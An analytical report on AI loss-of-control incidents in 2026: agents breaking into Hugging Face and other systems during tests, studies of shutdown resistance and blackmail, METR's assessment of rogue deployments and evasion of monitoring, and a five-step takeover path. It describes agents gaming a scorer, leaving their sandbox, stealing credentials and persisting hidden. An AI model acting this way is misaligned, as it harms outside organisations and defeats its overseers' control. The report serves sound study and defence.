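The Conficker worm began spreading between Windows computers in late 2008, through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and infected millions of them. The infected machines checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions. In 2009, a coalition of companies, researchers and internet authorities worked out the addresses in advance and registered or blocked them. This largely prevented the worm's makers from using the infected machines, but didn't remove the worm from them. Six years later, nearly a million computers were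 still infected, even though the makers had apparently abandoned the worm. Many owners either didn't know their computers were infected or had no strong reason to clean them.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* similarly distinguishes containing an AI system from neutralising it. The paper warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts people back where they started. An AI system could leave dormant copies on many devices and restart once the restrictions end. Containment was good enough for Conficker because the worm could not invent another way to receive instructions, but a capable agent might find one.

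Taking over a central server also works only if the infected machines depend on it. Many copies of the Toronto worm depended on the machines with graphics processors, so defenders could have disabled these copies by concentrating on those machines.

An AI system would be easier to remove than the Conficker worm in one respect, because a running language model uses much more computing power and is harder to overlook. Conficker used so little that it could stay unnoticed on a neglected office computer for years. A model's stored weights, however, are only large files and can remain on a disk without using a processor.

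### Planning for a rogue AI

Research on what governments should do in such a case is quite recent. RAND, a US research organisation, published several studies in 2025. One of them, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It describes ordinary security tools as essential but possibly insufficient, and warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

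They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, that governments track computing resources, and that developers write and rehearse escalation plans. These proposals are modest, but an agreed threshold might have helped the OpenAI on-call staff who let the test continue in June 2026.

In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through digital infrastructure with no known motive. Identifying the attacker emerged as a central need because it would shape how countries responded to one another. A government that mistook such agents for a foreign military operation might retaliate against a country that had no control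 over them.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the extreme case of an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. He examines three options the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice and finds serious problems with all of them.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Producing strong pulses across the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid fails. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

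Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but there is no single switch for it. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 12 organisations, nine of them in the United States. If all 12 stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and several hundred undersea cables, which Vermeer considers impossible to do quickly enough to help. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet, while finance, public safety and industrial control systems were also disrupted.

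The remaining option is to release other AI tools, either to use up the computing power that the rogue system needs or to find and delete it. This would cause less damage if it worked, but the tools are speculative and could also get out of control.

None of these measures would deal well with footholds. An account on a disconnected server still exists when the connection returns, and a system restored from an infected backup will contain whatever the intruder left there. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has spread this far. If people can locate the system, he thinks more limited measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would probably be better.

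*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends strengthening supplies of food, medicine and electricity so that emergency shutdowns would harm fewer people. Officials might then be more willing to order a shutdown before an AI system had spread to places that are hard to reach.

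## Why would an AI seek lasting access?

How hard an AI agent would try to keep its access depends on what it needs the access for. An agent that took a password only to finish a task would have no use for it afterward. An agent that was trying to stay running, or had plans of its own, would have reason to replace every foothold that responders removed.

The investigations of 2026 suggest that agents sought lasting access mostly to complete their tasks. But an agent may also repeat habits that earned rewards in training, even where they don't help, or collect access for other agents to use. It might try to stop people from switching it off, or pursue an aim that continues from one task to the next, such as gaining influence. An agent could save a password for any of these reasons, so investigators need cases where different motives would lead to different actions.

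### The classical argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a program whose goal is to play good chess, which should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies similar reasoning to resources, since most goals require computing power and more of it usually allows better results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence, because many different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

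The argument applies to footholds. Suppose an agent has created an account on a server and finished its work there. It estimates a 10% chance that the job will need more work, which it could do only with the account. Keeping the account raises its chance of success by up to ten percentage points, and deleting it doesn't improve that chance at all. If the agent's only goal is to finish the job, it should keep the account, whatever the job is.

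The main objection is that an agent can have several goals at once. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may also value people's wishes, which could outweigh the benefit of staying on. In the example, the agent would delete the account if it considered leaving an unapproved account in place worse than losing a tenth of the job's value. The classical argument shows that lasting access is useful for most goals, but whether an agent would seek it depends on everything else the agent values. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would badly damage many goals, so the conclusion that an agent would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause one requires further assumptions.

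The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a formal version of this argument. Under six assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it interfered with the button. But an agent's preferences could also depend on what people have asked it to do. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

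Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* partly supports the classical argument. It argues that even an agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and that preserve those desires. Keeping a spare login arguably leaves less to chance. But this leaning is much weaker than a drive that overrides instructions.

I̶n practice, the objection is only reassuring if developers succeed in giving agents the competing goal and making it strong enough.

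### Impossible tasks and rewarded habits

OpenAI's agents had an obvious reason to look for help, because many of them couldn't do their tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be extremely hard rather than impossible, but an agent that can't find a solution has much the same reason to look for help in either case.

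Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Some could reason for far longer than any of the company's products allow. The extra time gave an agent more opportunity to try other methods after the permitted ones had failed.

Training had made those other methods more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its tools didn't allow this. It took full control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour comes before a reward, whether or not the designers intended it. OpenAI found that, in at least one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed their infrastructure more often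 as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply, although the overall rate of such communication stayed about the same.

These trends don't prove that the rewards caused the attack, but Anthropic has evidence closer to a controlled comparison. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its ordinary models, none of which attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The simulation made the hacking easy, so the difference reflects willingness more than skill.

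A model's behavior can also depend heavily on the instructions and software it runs with. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products than when they ran without them.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of starting the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce a valid answer to any ExploitGym task. They didn't just submit these answers, because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got them. They attacked a company largely to learn how to defeat the check they expected. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

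Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
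| Following an assignment or division of work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. The 66 is the most interesting figure for lasting access because it suggests that many agents saw credentials as generally worth having. Agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful to share.

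Only 21 agents joined partly to help others, but some agents gave up their own runs in the group's experiments. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, since they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others gave in to pressure from agents recruiting volunteers. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

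These sacrifices are evidence against self-preservation as the main motive. Agents did save notes on the board in case an unexpected restart erased their recent memory, but they preserved the work, often at the expense of their own runs.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One decided to continue, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hijacked system, another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

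### Anthropic's resampling experiments

Anthropic's researchers used resampling to find out why its models had broken into outside systems, much as AISI's researchers did with their own incident. They went back to a chosen point in a recorded run, changed some of what the model had seen, and let it continue from there many times. If the model then behaved differently, the change probably mattered, and if it didn't, its stated reasons may not have determined its actions.

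The researchers identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Claude Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, so the researchers reran the episode from just before it committed to publishing a malicious package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs. It abandoned its original route only after receiving an explicit message that the system was real, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

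The other fault, recklessness, is a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. A reminder to stay within the assigned systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when three steps came in between. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It suggests that a rule given at the start of a run of nearly 2,000 steps may have little influence by the end.

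The other models had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. It was active on the company's system in about 69% of reruns. This fell to 23% when a notice on the system denied access, and to zero with a direct note from the operator. The internal research model had originally stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

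Some of the models would readily have given up their tasks, which an agent whose main aim was to keep running would not have done. When the researchers gave the internal research model a way to end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task in every rerun that started from the point where its target disappeared. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times during the real incident, but a configuration mistake stopped the command from working.

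Training can also teach a model to give up. Anthropic prepared tasks with a real obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without them. It released the version trained without them, partly because staff found it more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake.

Anthropic then tested its models in two new simulations. In one, the only solution to a hacking challenge lay outside the permitted systems. Severely harmful actions could include faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into someone else's system. The other simulation involved ordinary programming and data work that an agent could not finish without testing the limits of its sandbox.

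| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models did much better, but 31% is still high for actions this serious. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the software running the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

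Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four real incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. This is important evidence against self-preservation and longer-term aims, at least for these models. However, Anthropic developed the models and studied the fourth incident less closely than the others. METR has agreed to investigate all four independently. The separate AISI incident did involve deception, but the agent was still trying to complete its challenge.

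### How access outlasts the task

An agent without long-term goals can still create long-term access. During a task that takes days, tokens expire and machines restart, so a lasting account is more useful than a temporary one. If training rewards only the final result, the agent has no incentive to delete the account when the task ends, because doing so is extra work.

Many agents never get the chance to undo their changes. The early version of Opus 4.6 changed an outside system's settings to make that system easier to enter, and its run later ended when it used up its budget. The internal research model put a remote-control program on an outside machine before it recognised its mistake.

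If later agents with similar tasks use and extend what they find, the result could look like one intruder keeping access for months, even if no agent had an aim that lasted more than a few days.

### Tests of self-preservation and shutdown

Some experiments have tested directly for self-preservation. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* describes research by Apollo in which several leading models tried to get around oversight and copy their own weights elsewhere when placed in situations that encouraged misbehaviour. In a 2025 Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down.

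Thorstad considers a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive test of resistance to shutdown. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

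Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether when the instructions explained how to comply. The models also stopped resisting when they were told the reason for the shutdown, that a more capable system would replace them and they would be erased. If they had been trying to preserve themselves, this information should have made them resist more. Most of the original resistance therefore looks like an attempt to finish the maths problems, though this explains Grok 4's results less well.

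### Do staged tests predict real conduct?

Thorstad thinks the shutdown study provides little evidence about catastrophic situations. It was a single study of one harmless task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. These are good reasons not to treat the 95% figure as a forecast. But Thorstad wrote in June 2026, and the next month agents did real damage while pursuing tasks people had given them.

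*A Behavioural Framework* argues for staged tests. It scored 13 models on 29 short tests of motive, capability and evasion of monitoring, then ran them through 400 longer cases in which a model could pursue a harmful aim. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, accounting for about 70% of the variation between models. For individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, accounting for about a third of the variation. However, the longer cases were also simulations, and they were built from the same traits that the short tests measured. The result shows that short simulated tests can predict the results of longer ones, but not how well either predicts events outside a laboratory.

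Anthropic's tests before release, however, gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5, because the company had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution. The later simulations did rank Mythos 5 worst, but Anthropic designed them with the incident in mind.

Simulated rates can also be too high or too low. Every model that took a severely harmful action in Anthropic's hacking simulation had correctly described some part of the situation as fake, and might have been more careful with real people. In AISI's replication, suspicion of a test may have made some models more careful. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for estimating how often an agent will do harm.

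Anthropic is adding tests with impossible tasks, thousands of steps and several agents working at once. To learn about footholds, researchers could also count the accounts, keys and altered settings that remain after each run.

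## How capable would an AI need to be for footholds to become loss of control?

An AI system wouldn't need superhuman abilities to collect many footholds. Keeping them once people notice and start removing them is much harder, and the agents that researchers studied in early 2026 were bad at it. Models have since become far better at breaking into networks, but there is little public evidence about whether they have become better at keeping their access.

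### Why modest ability might be enough

An AI system could gain a lot of access with fairly ordinary skills, because it can use credentials that people have failed to secure. Companies connect their systems to one another, so tokens stored at one company can give access to the records of hundreds of others, as they did in the Drift theft. Millions of credentials are exposed, and GitGuardian found that most of those leaked in 2025 still worked.

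An AI system can also try many times. Suppose an agent has only one chance in 200 of finding a way into a company. If 700 agents try independently (about the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face), the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995^700 ≈ 0.97

The access a group of agents can gain depends more on its most successful member than on its average one, because the others can use whatever that member finds. In July, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol read protected data at Hugging Face with a credential that another agent had stolen, though the model later failed every attempt at a difficult AISI hacking test.

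The 97% figure is too high for real agents because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways. The incidents of 2026 still support this part of the argument well, since agents often used access that people had left exposed.

### What it takes to keep access

After getting in, an AI system would have to maintain its footholds to stay, because tokens expire, owners wipe machines and companies replace old software. It would also need money or somebody else's hardware, and it would have to avoid detection or survive the response.

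Agents have not been good at earning money. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It made $0 across four runs. The transcript also describes an AI system that ran a shop in San Francisco, ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale.

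The replication experiments showed that hardware is less of a problem for a small open-weight model than for a leading one. The weights of leading models are also better protected. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights.

Secrecy may be the hardest requirement. Suppose an agent has to take 200 actions to maintain its access, and each has a 1% chance of raising an alert that somebody investigates. The probability that it gets through all 200 unnoticed is

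0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

Adding more agents helps an intruder get in, but it makes this problem worse, because every agent is another source of alerts.

Agents also get faster feedback on breaking in than on staying hidden. An agent that tries a password finds out immediately whether it works and can try something else. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that agents can finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress is easy to check, and gives finding security flaws as an example. An agent trying to stay hidden may not find out about a mistake until somebody shuts it down, so it has little chance to improve by trial and error.

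An AI system needs little skill to keep a foothold that nobody is looking for. A forgotten service account, for example, can work for years without any skill from whoever holds its key. Modest ability may therefore be enough for long-lasting access, but loss of control also requires that people who know about the access can't end it without unacceptable losses.

### METR's assessment of four companies

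METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides the most direct evidence on this question. METR investigated whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, and how robust it would be against different levels of security. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI.

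METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. A small deployment could mean one with enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model.

As part of this work, METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a hostile version of Claude. He found weaknesses in the company's defences that an agent could have used, but the models were poor at exploiting such weaknesses. When he gave Anthropic's best internal models 32 strategies for getting past its monitoring, half of them effective, they did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones. Agents also drew attention to themselves with clumsy attempts at concealment and incoherent excuses.

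Rein estimated that a rogue Claude would be caught within days, or weeks at most. It might leave behind changes that make later sabotage easier, but he expected the company to find and reverse most of them. That expectation is the weakest part of his reassurance, because another agent could continue from a single missed foothold.

The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact private information or leave the study without a public announcement. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant. All this probably makes the report somewhat more favorable to the companies than a compulsory inspection would have been.

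The assessment's age is a bigger limitation. It ended on March 16, 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's latest results show how quickly one of the necessary skills has improved. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI and the security company SpecterOps then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find, and it followed many recommended security practices.

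Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it the first time AISI tested them, with no human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
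| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed and tested their own theories about the network and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the institute had disabled the models' hacking safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. A setup mistake also gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The head start makes it hard to say how the models would have done if they had started outside the network.

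The lack of defenders matters most for loss of control, because the test measured whether a model could find and use a way through a network but not whether it could stay there while people tried to remove it. The speed is still worrying, since companies typically take far longer than 15 hours to discover an intrusion.

Results on real products are less dramatic. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. The best public results still fall somewhat short of an ability to break into anything.

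AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches this level if it can develop working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. The definition covers breaking in but doesn't mention staying hidden or keeping access after defenders respond, so a model could meet it and still be bad at keeping footholds.

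### How much depends on limited ability?

Anthropic's assessment of its own models depends partly on that difference. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, opens with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, notes that the company nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

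METR reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

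Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's own review of their work.

If the risk is low because models aren't yet capable enough, it will rise as developers improve them, unless safeguards improve as well. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its argument, that its models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

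In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Axios that recent advances had made these models "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests".

The article's many sources are hard to dismiss, but it doesn't describe the tests. "Hard to contain" could describe a model that briefly reached a forbidden website or one that kept hidden access for a month, and these would have very different implications for loss of control. Sources also disagreed about whether the problem is fixable. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

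Anthropic's point is especially relevant because some people at both companies have discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would also leave the most capable agents working close to the computers, code and weights that a rogue deployment would need.

### From a hidden deployment to hard power

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has described how a takeover could begin inside an AI company. In an essay written in a personal capacity in August 2026, Cotra set out a path with roughly five steps:

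1. Agents establish a hidden, lasting deployment on the company's own machines.
2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that could expose it.
3. They bring newer and more capable models into the group, and try to make sure those models serve the group's interests.
4. The company hands over more and more work, until the group controls both the company's operations and the development of future AI systems.
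5. Governments and armed forces have come to depend on those systems by then, and the group uses this dependence to seize hard power.

An AI system on this path wouldn't need to earn money, find suitable hardware or move enormous files across the internet. The company would pay for the electricity and train the next generation of models. This makes the path more plausible than a leading model escaping and trying to keep running on stolen machines. The system would still have to stay hidden, probably for much longer than any agent is known to have managed.

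Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. This is a judgement about how much worse the agents' behaviour had become, not a 50% probability. Cotra also forecast that leading agents would likely be capable of a hidden, lasting deployment within six months, by around the end of February 2027. Cotra later expanded the essay to clarify that the six months apply only to this first step, and gave no date for a takeover.

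The third step seems the most speculative. A newer model might report the older ones or not help them. Agents running on different models cooperated in July 2026, and the investigators found no case in which an agent alerted a human. But those agents faced the same kind of test and had something to gain from sharing. Nobody has seen agents recruit a later model into a plan that lasts beyond their tasks.

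The July agents also made little effort to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have tried harder if they had been focused on human investigators instead of an automated scorer. But Rein's results from the spring suggest that the models of that time would have hidden badly even if they had tried.

### Multiplying the steps

It is tempting to estimate the chance of such a path by giving each step a probability and multiplying. If each of the five has a 50% chance, the result is about 3%:

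0.5^5 ≈ 0.03

If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is about 33%. Two people who disagree only moderately about each step could therefore reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

The bigger problem is that the steps depend on one another. Suppose there are two kinds of company, equally common. At a careless one, agents have a 90% chance of completing each step, and at a careful one they have a 10% chance. The average for each step is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five is now

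(0.9^5 + 0.1^5) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.30

This is about ten times the original answer because success at one step is evidence that the agent will succeed at the next. Agents that have completed the first step are probably in a careless company, so their chance of completing the second is 82% rather than 50%.

Repeated attempts can also raise the chance of success. If agents could try the whole path 20 times, with an independent 3% chance each time, they would have nearly an even chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts are not independent when defenders learn from them, and a company that discovers one hidden deployment will search for others. The benefit also depends on which step the agents can repeat. Ten attempts at the first step alone would make success at that step almost certain, but if the other four steps stayed at 50%, the overall chance would only rise from about 3% to 6%.

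The number of steps also depends partly on how someone chooses to divide the story. Dividing the same story into ten steps and giving each an 80% chance produces an overall probability of 11%. A calculation for one path also leaves out every other way things could go wrong.

These calculations are useful for deciding what to protect, but the 3%, 30% and 33% figures are not forecasts. For example, a company that can reliably detect hidden deployments makes every later step on Cotra's path much less likely.

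### Is this mainly a containment problem?

Some security professionals think the incidents of 2026 have more to do with careless testing than with dangerous new abilities. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called OpenAI's case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* makes the same argument about Anthropic's first three incidents, in which the models succeeded through common failings such as weak passwords and reused credentials, not previously unknown flaws. McKerchar concludes that the controls that stop human intruders will also stop AI ones.

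This is a strong argument. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of hacking agents a shared route to the internet, and Anthropic's outside tester left a connection open by mistake. Both problems were much easier to fix than a model's motives. Still, McKerchar doesn't conclude that the risk is small. The same article recommends assuming that an autonomous agent can reach the whole internet until its containment is proven to prevent this, and rehearsing a response that works at machine speed.

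Containment, though, explains only how the agents got out, not why they then attacked strangers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among criticisms of Anthropic the company's letter to Congress, which called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position the company later retreated from. In its August account of the changes it was making, Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems.

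Better basic security may also not be enough against the newest models. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face, and Zero Energy already followed many of the practices security professionals recommend. The test doesn't refute McKerchar, because the basics include monitoring and a quick response, which AISI's network lacked. But it suggests that a well-built network is no longer safe if nobody monitors it.

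For decades, security professionals have recommended strong passwords and prompt replacement of keys, yet many leaked credentials still work years later. If these basic measures decide the outcome, many organisations are poorly protected.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

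Their view is most persuasive about the end of Cotra's path, because a government chooses how much to depend on AI systems and can keep other ways of working. It is less reassuring about the beginning, because the leading AI companies hand work to agents faster than almost anyone else. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

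### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders can use the same models as intruders, and they have some advantages. They own the network, so they can run a model against it first and fix what it finds. If the costs in AISI's test are any guide, this would be far cheaper than hiring a team of experts. They can also read the logs, disconnect machines and rebuild from clean copies. To discover an intruder, they may need to notice only one mistake during its entire stay.

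However, finding a weakness is usually quicker than repairing it, and an intruder needs only one that is still open. A model might list 50 problems overnight, but somebody then has to fix them without interrupting payroll or a hospital's booking system.

Access to models is uneven too. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and the safety filters on commercial models then hindered the company's responders. If the strongest models stay inside a few AI companies, an organisation that one of these models attacks by accident will have to defend itself with a weaker one. Giving trusted defenders early access would reduce this gap, but it would also put more copies of powerful hacking tools into use.

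Zero Energy can't show whether attackers or defenders benefit more, because it included only an attacker. After the results came out, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience without waiting for an answer.

The capability needed will probably differ between organisations. A large bank can use a model to test its systems every night and pay people to deal with what it finds. A small firm with one part-time administrator may never run such a test, and it has little that most intruders would want to steal. But an AI system could use that firm's server just as well as the bank's if it only needed somewhere to store stolen keys or run the small program that calls a model elsewhere.

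## What must developers and infrastructure providers do by law or promise?

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, a day after tracing it to its own tests. About three weeks later, a California official said state law had not required a report. California, New York and the European Union have laws on advanced AI, but the American laws mostly require a report only after an incident has injured someone or caused enormous damage. Cloud providers and software makers have separate duties, but package registries have almost none.

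### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that addresses the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

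Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of incident count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.
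- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

An AI system could therefore copy its weights to a rented machine, or hold working accounts at a dozen companies, and the developer might not have to report it if nobody was hurt.

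SB 53 also makes some promises legally binding, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that OpenAI may have broken this rule by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

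New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law on March 27, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't extend the deadline by taking longer to reach a formal conclusion. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

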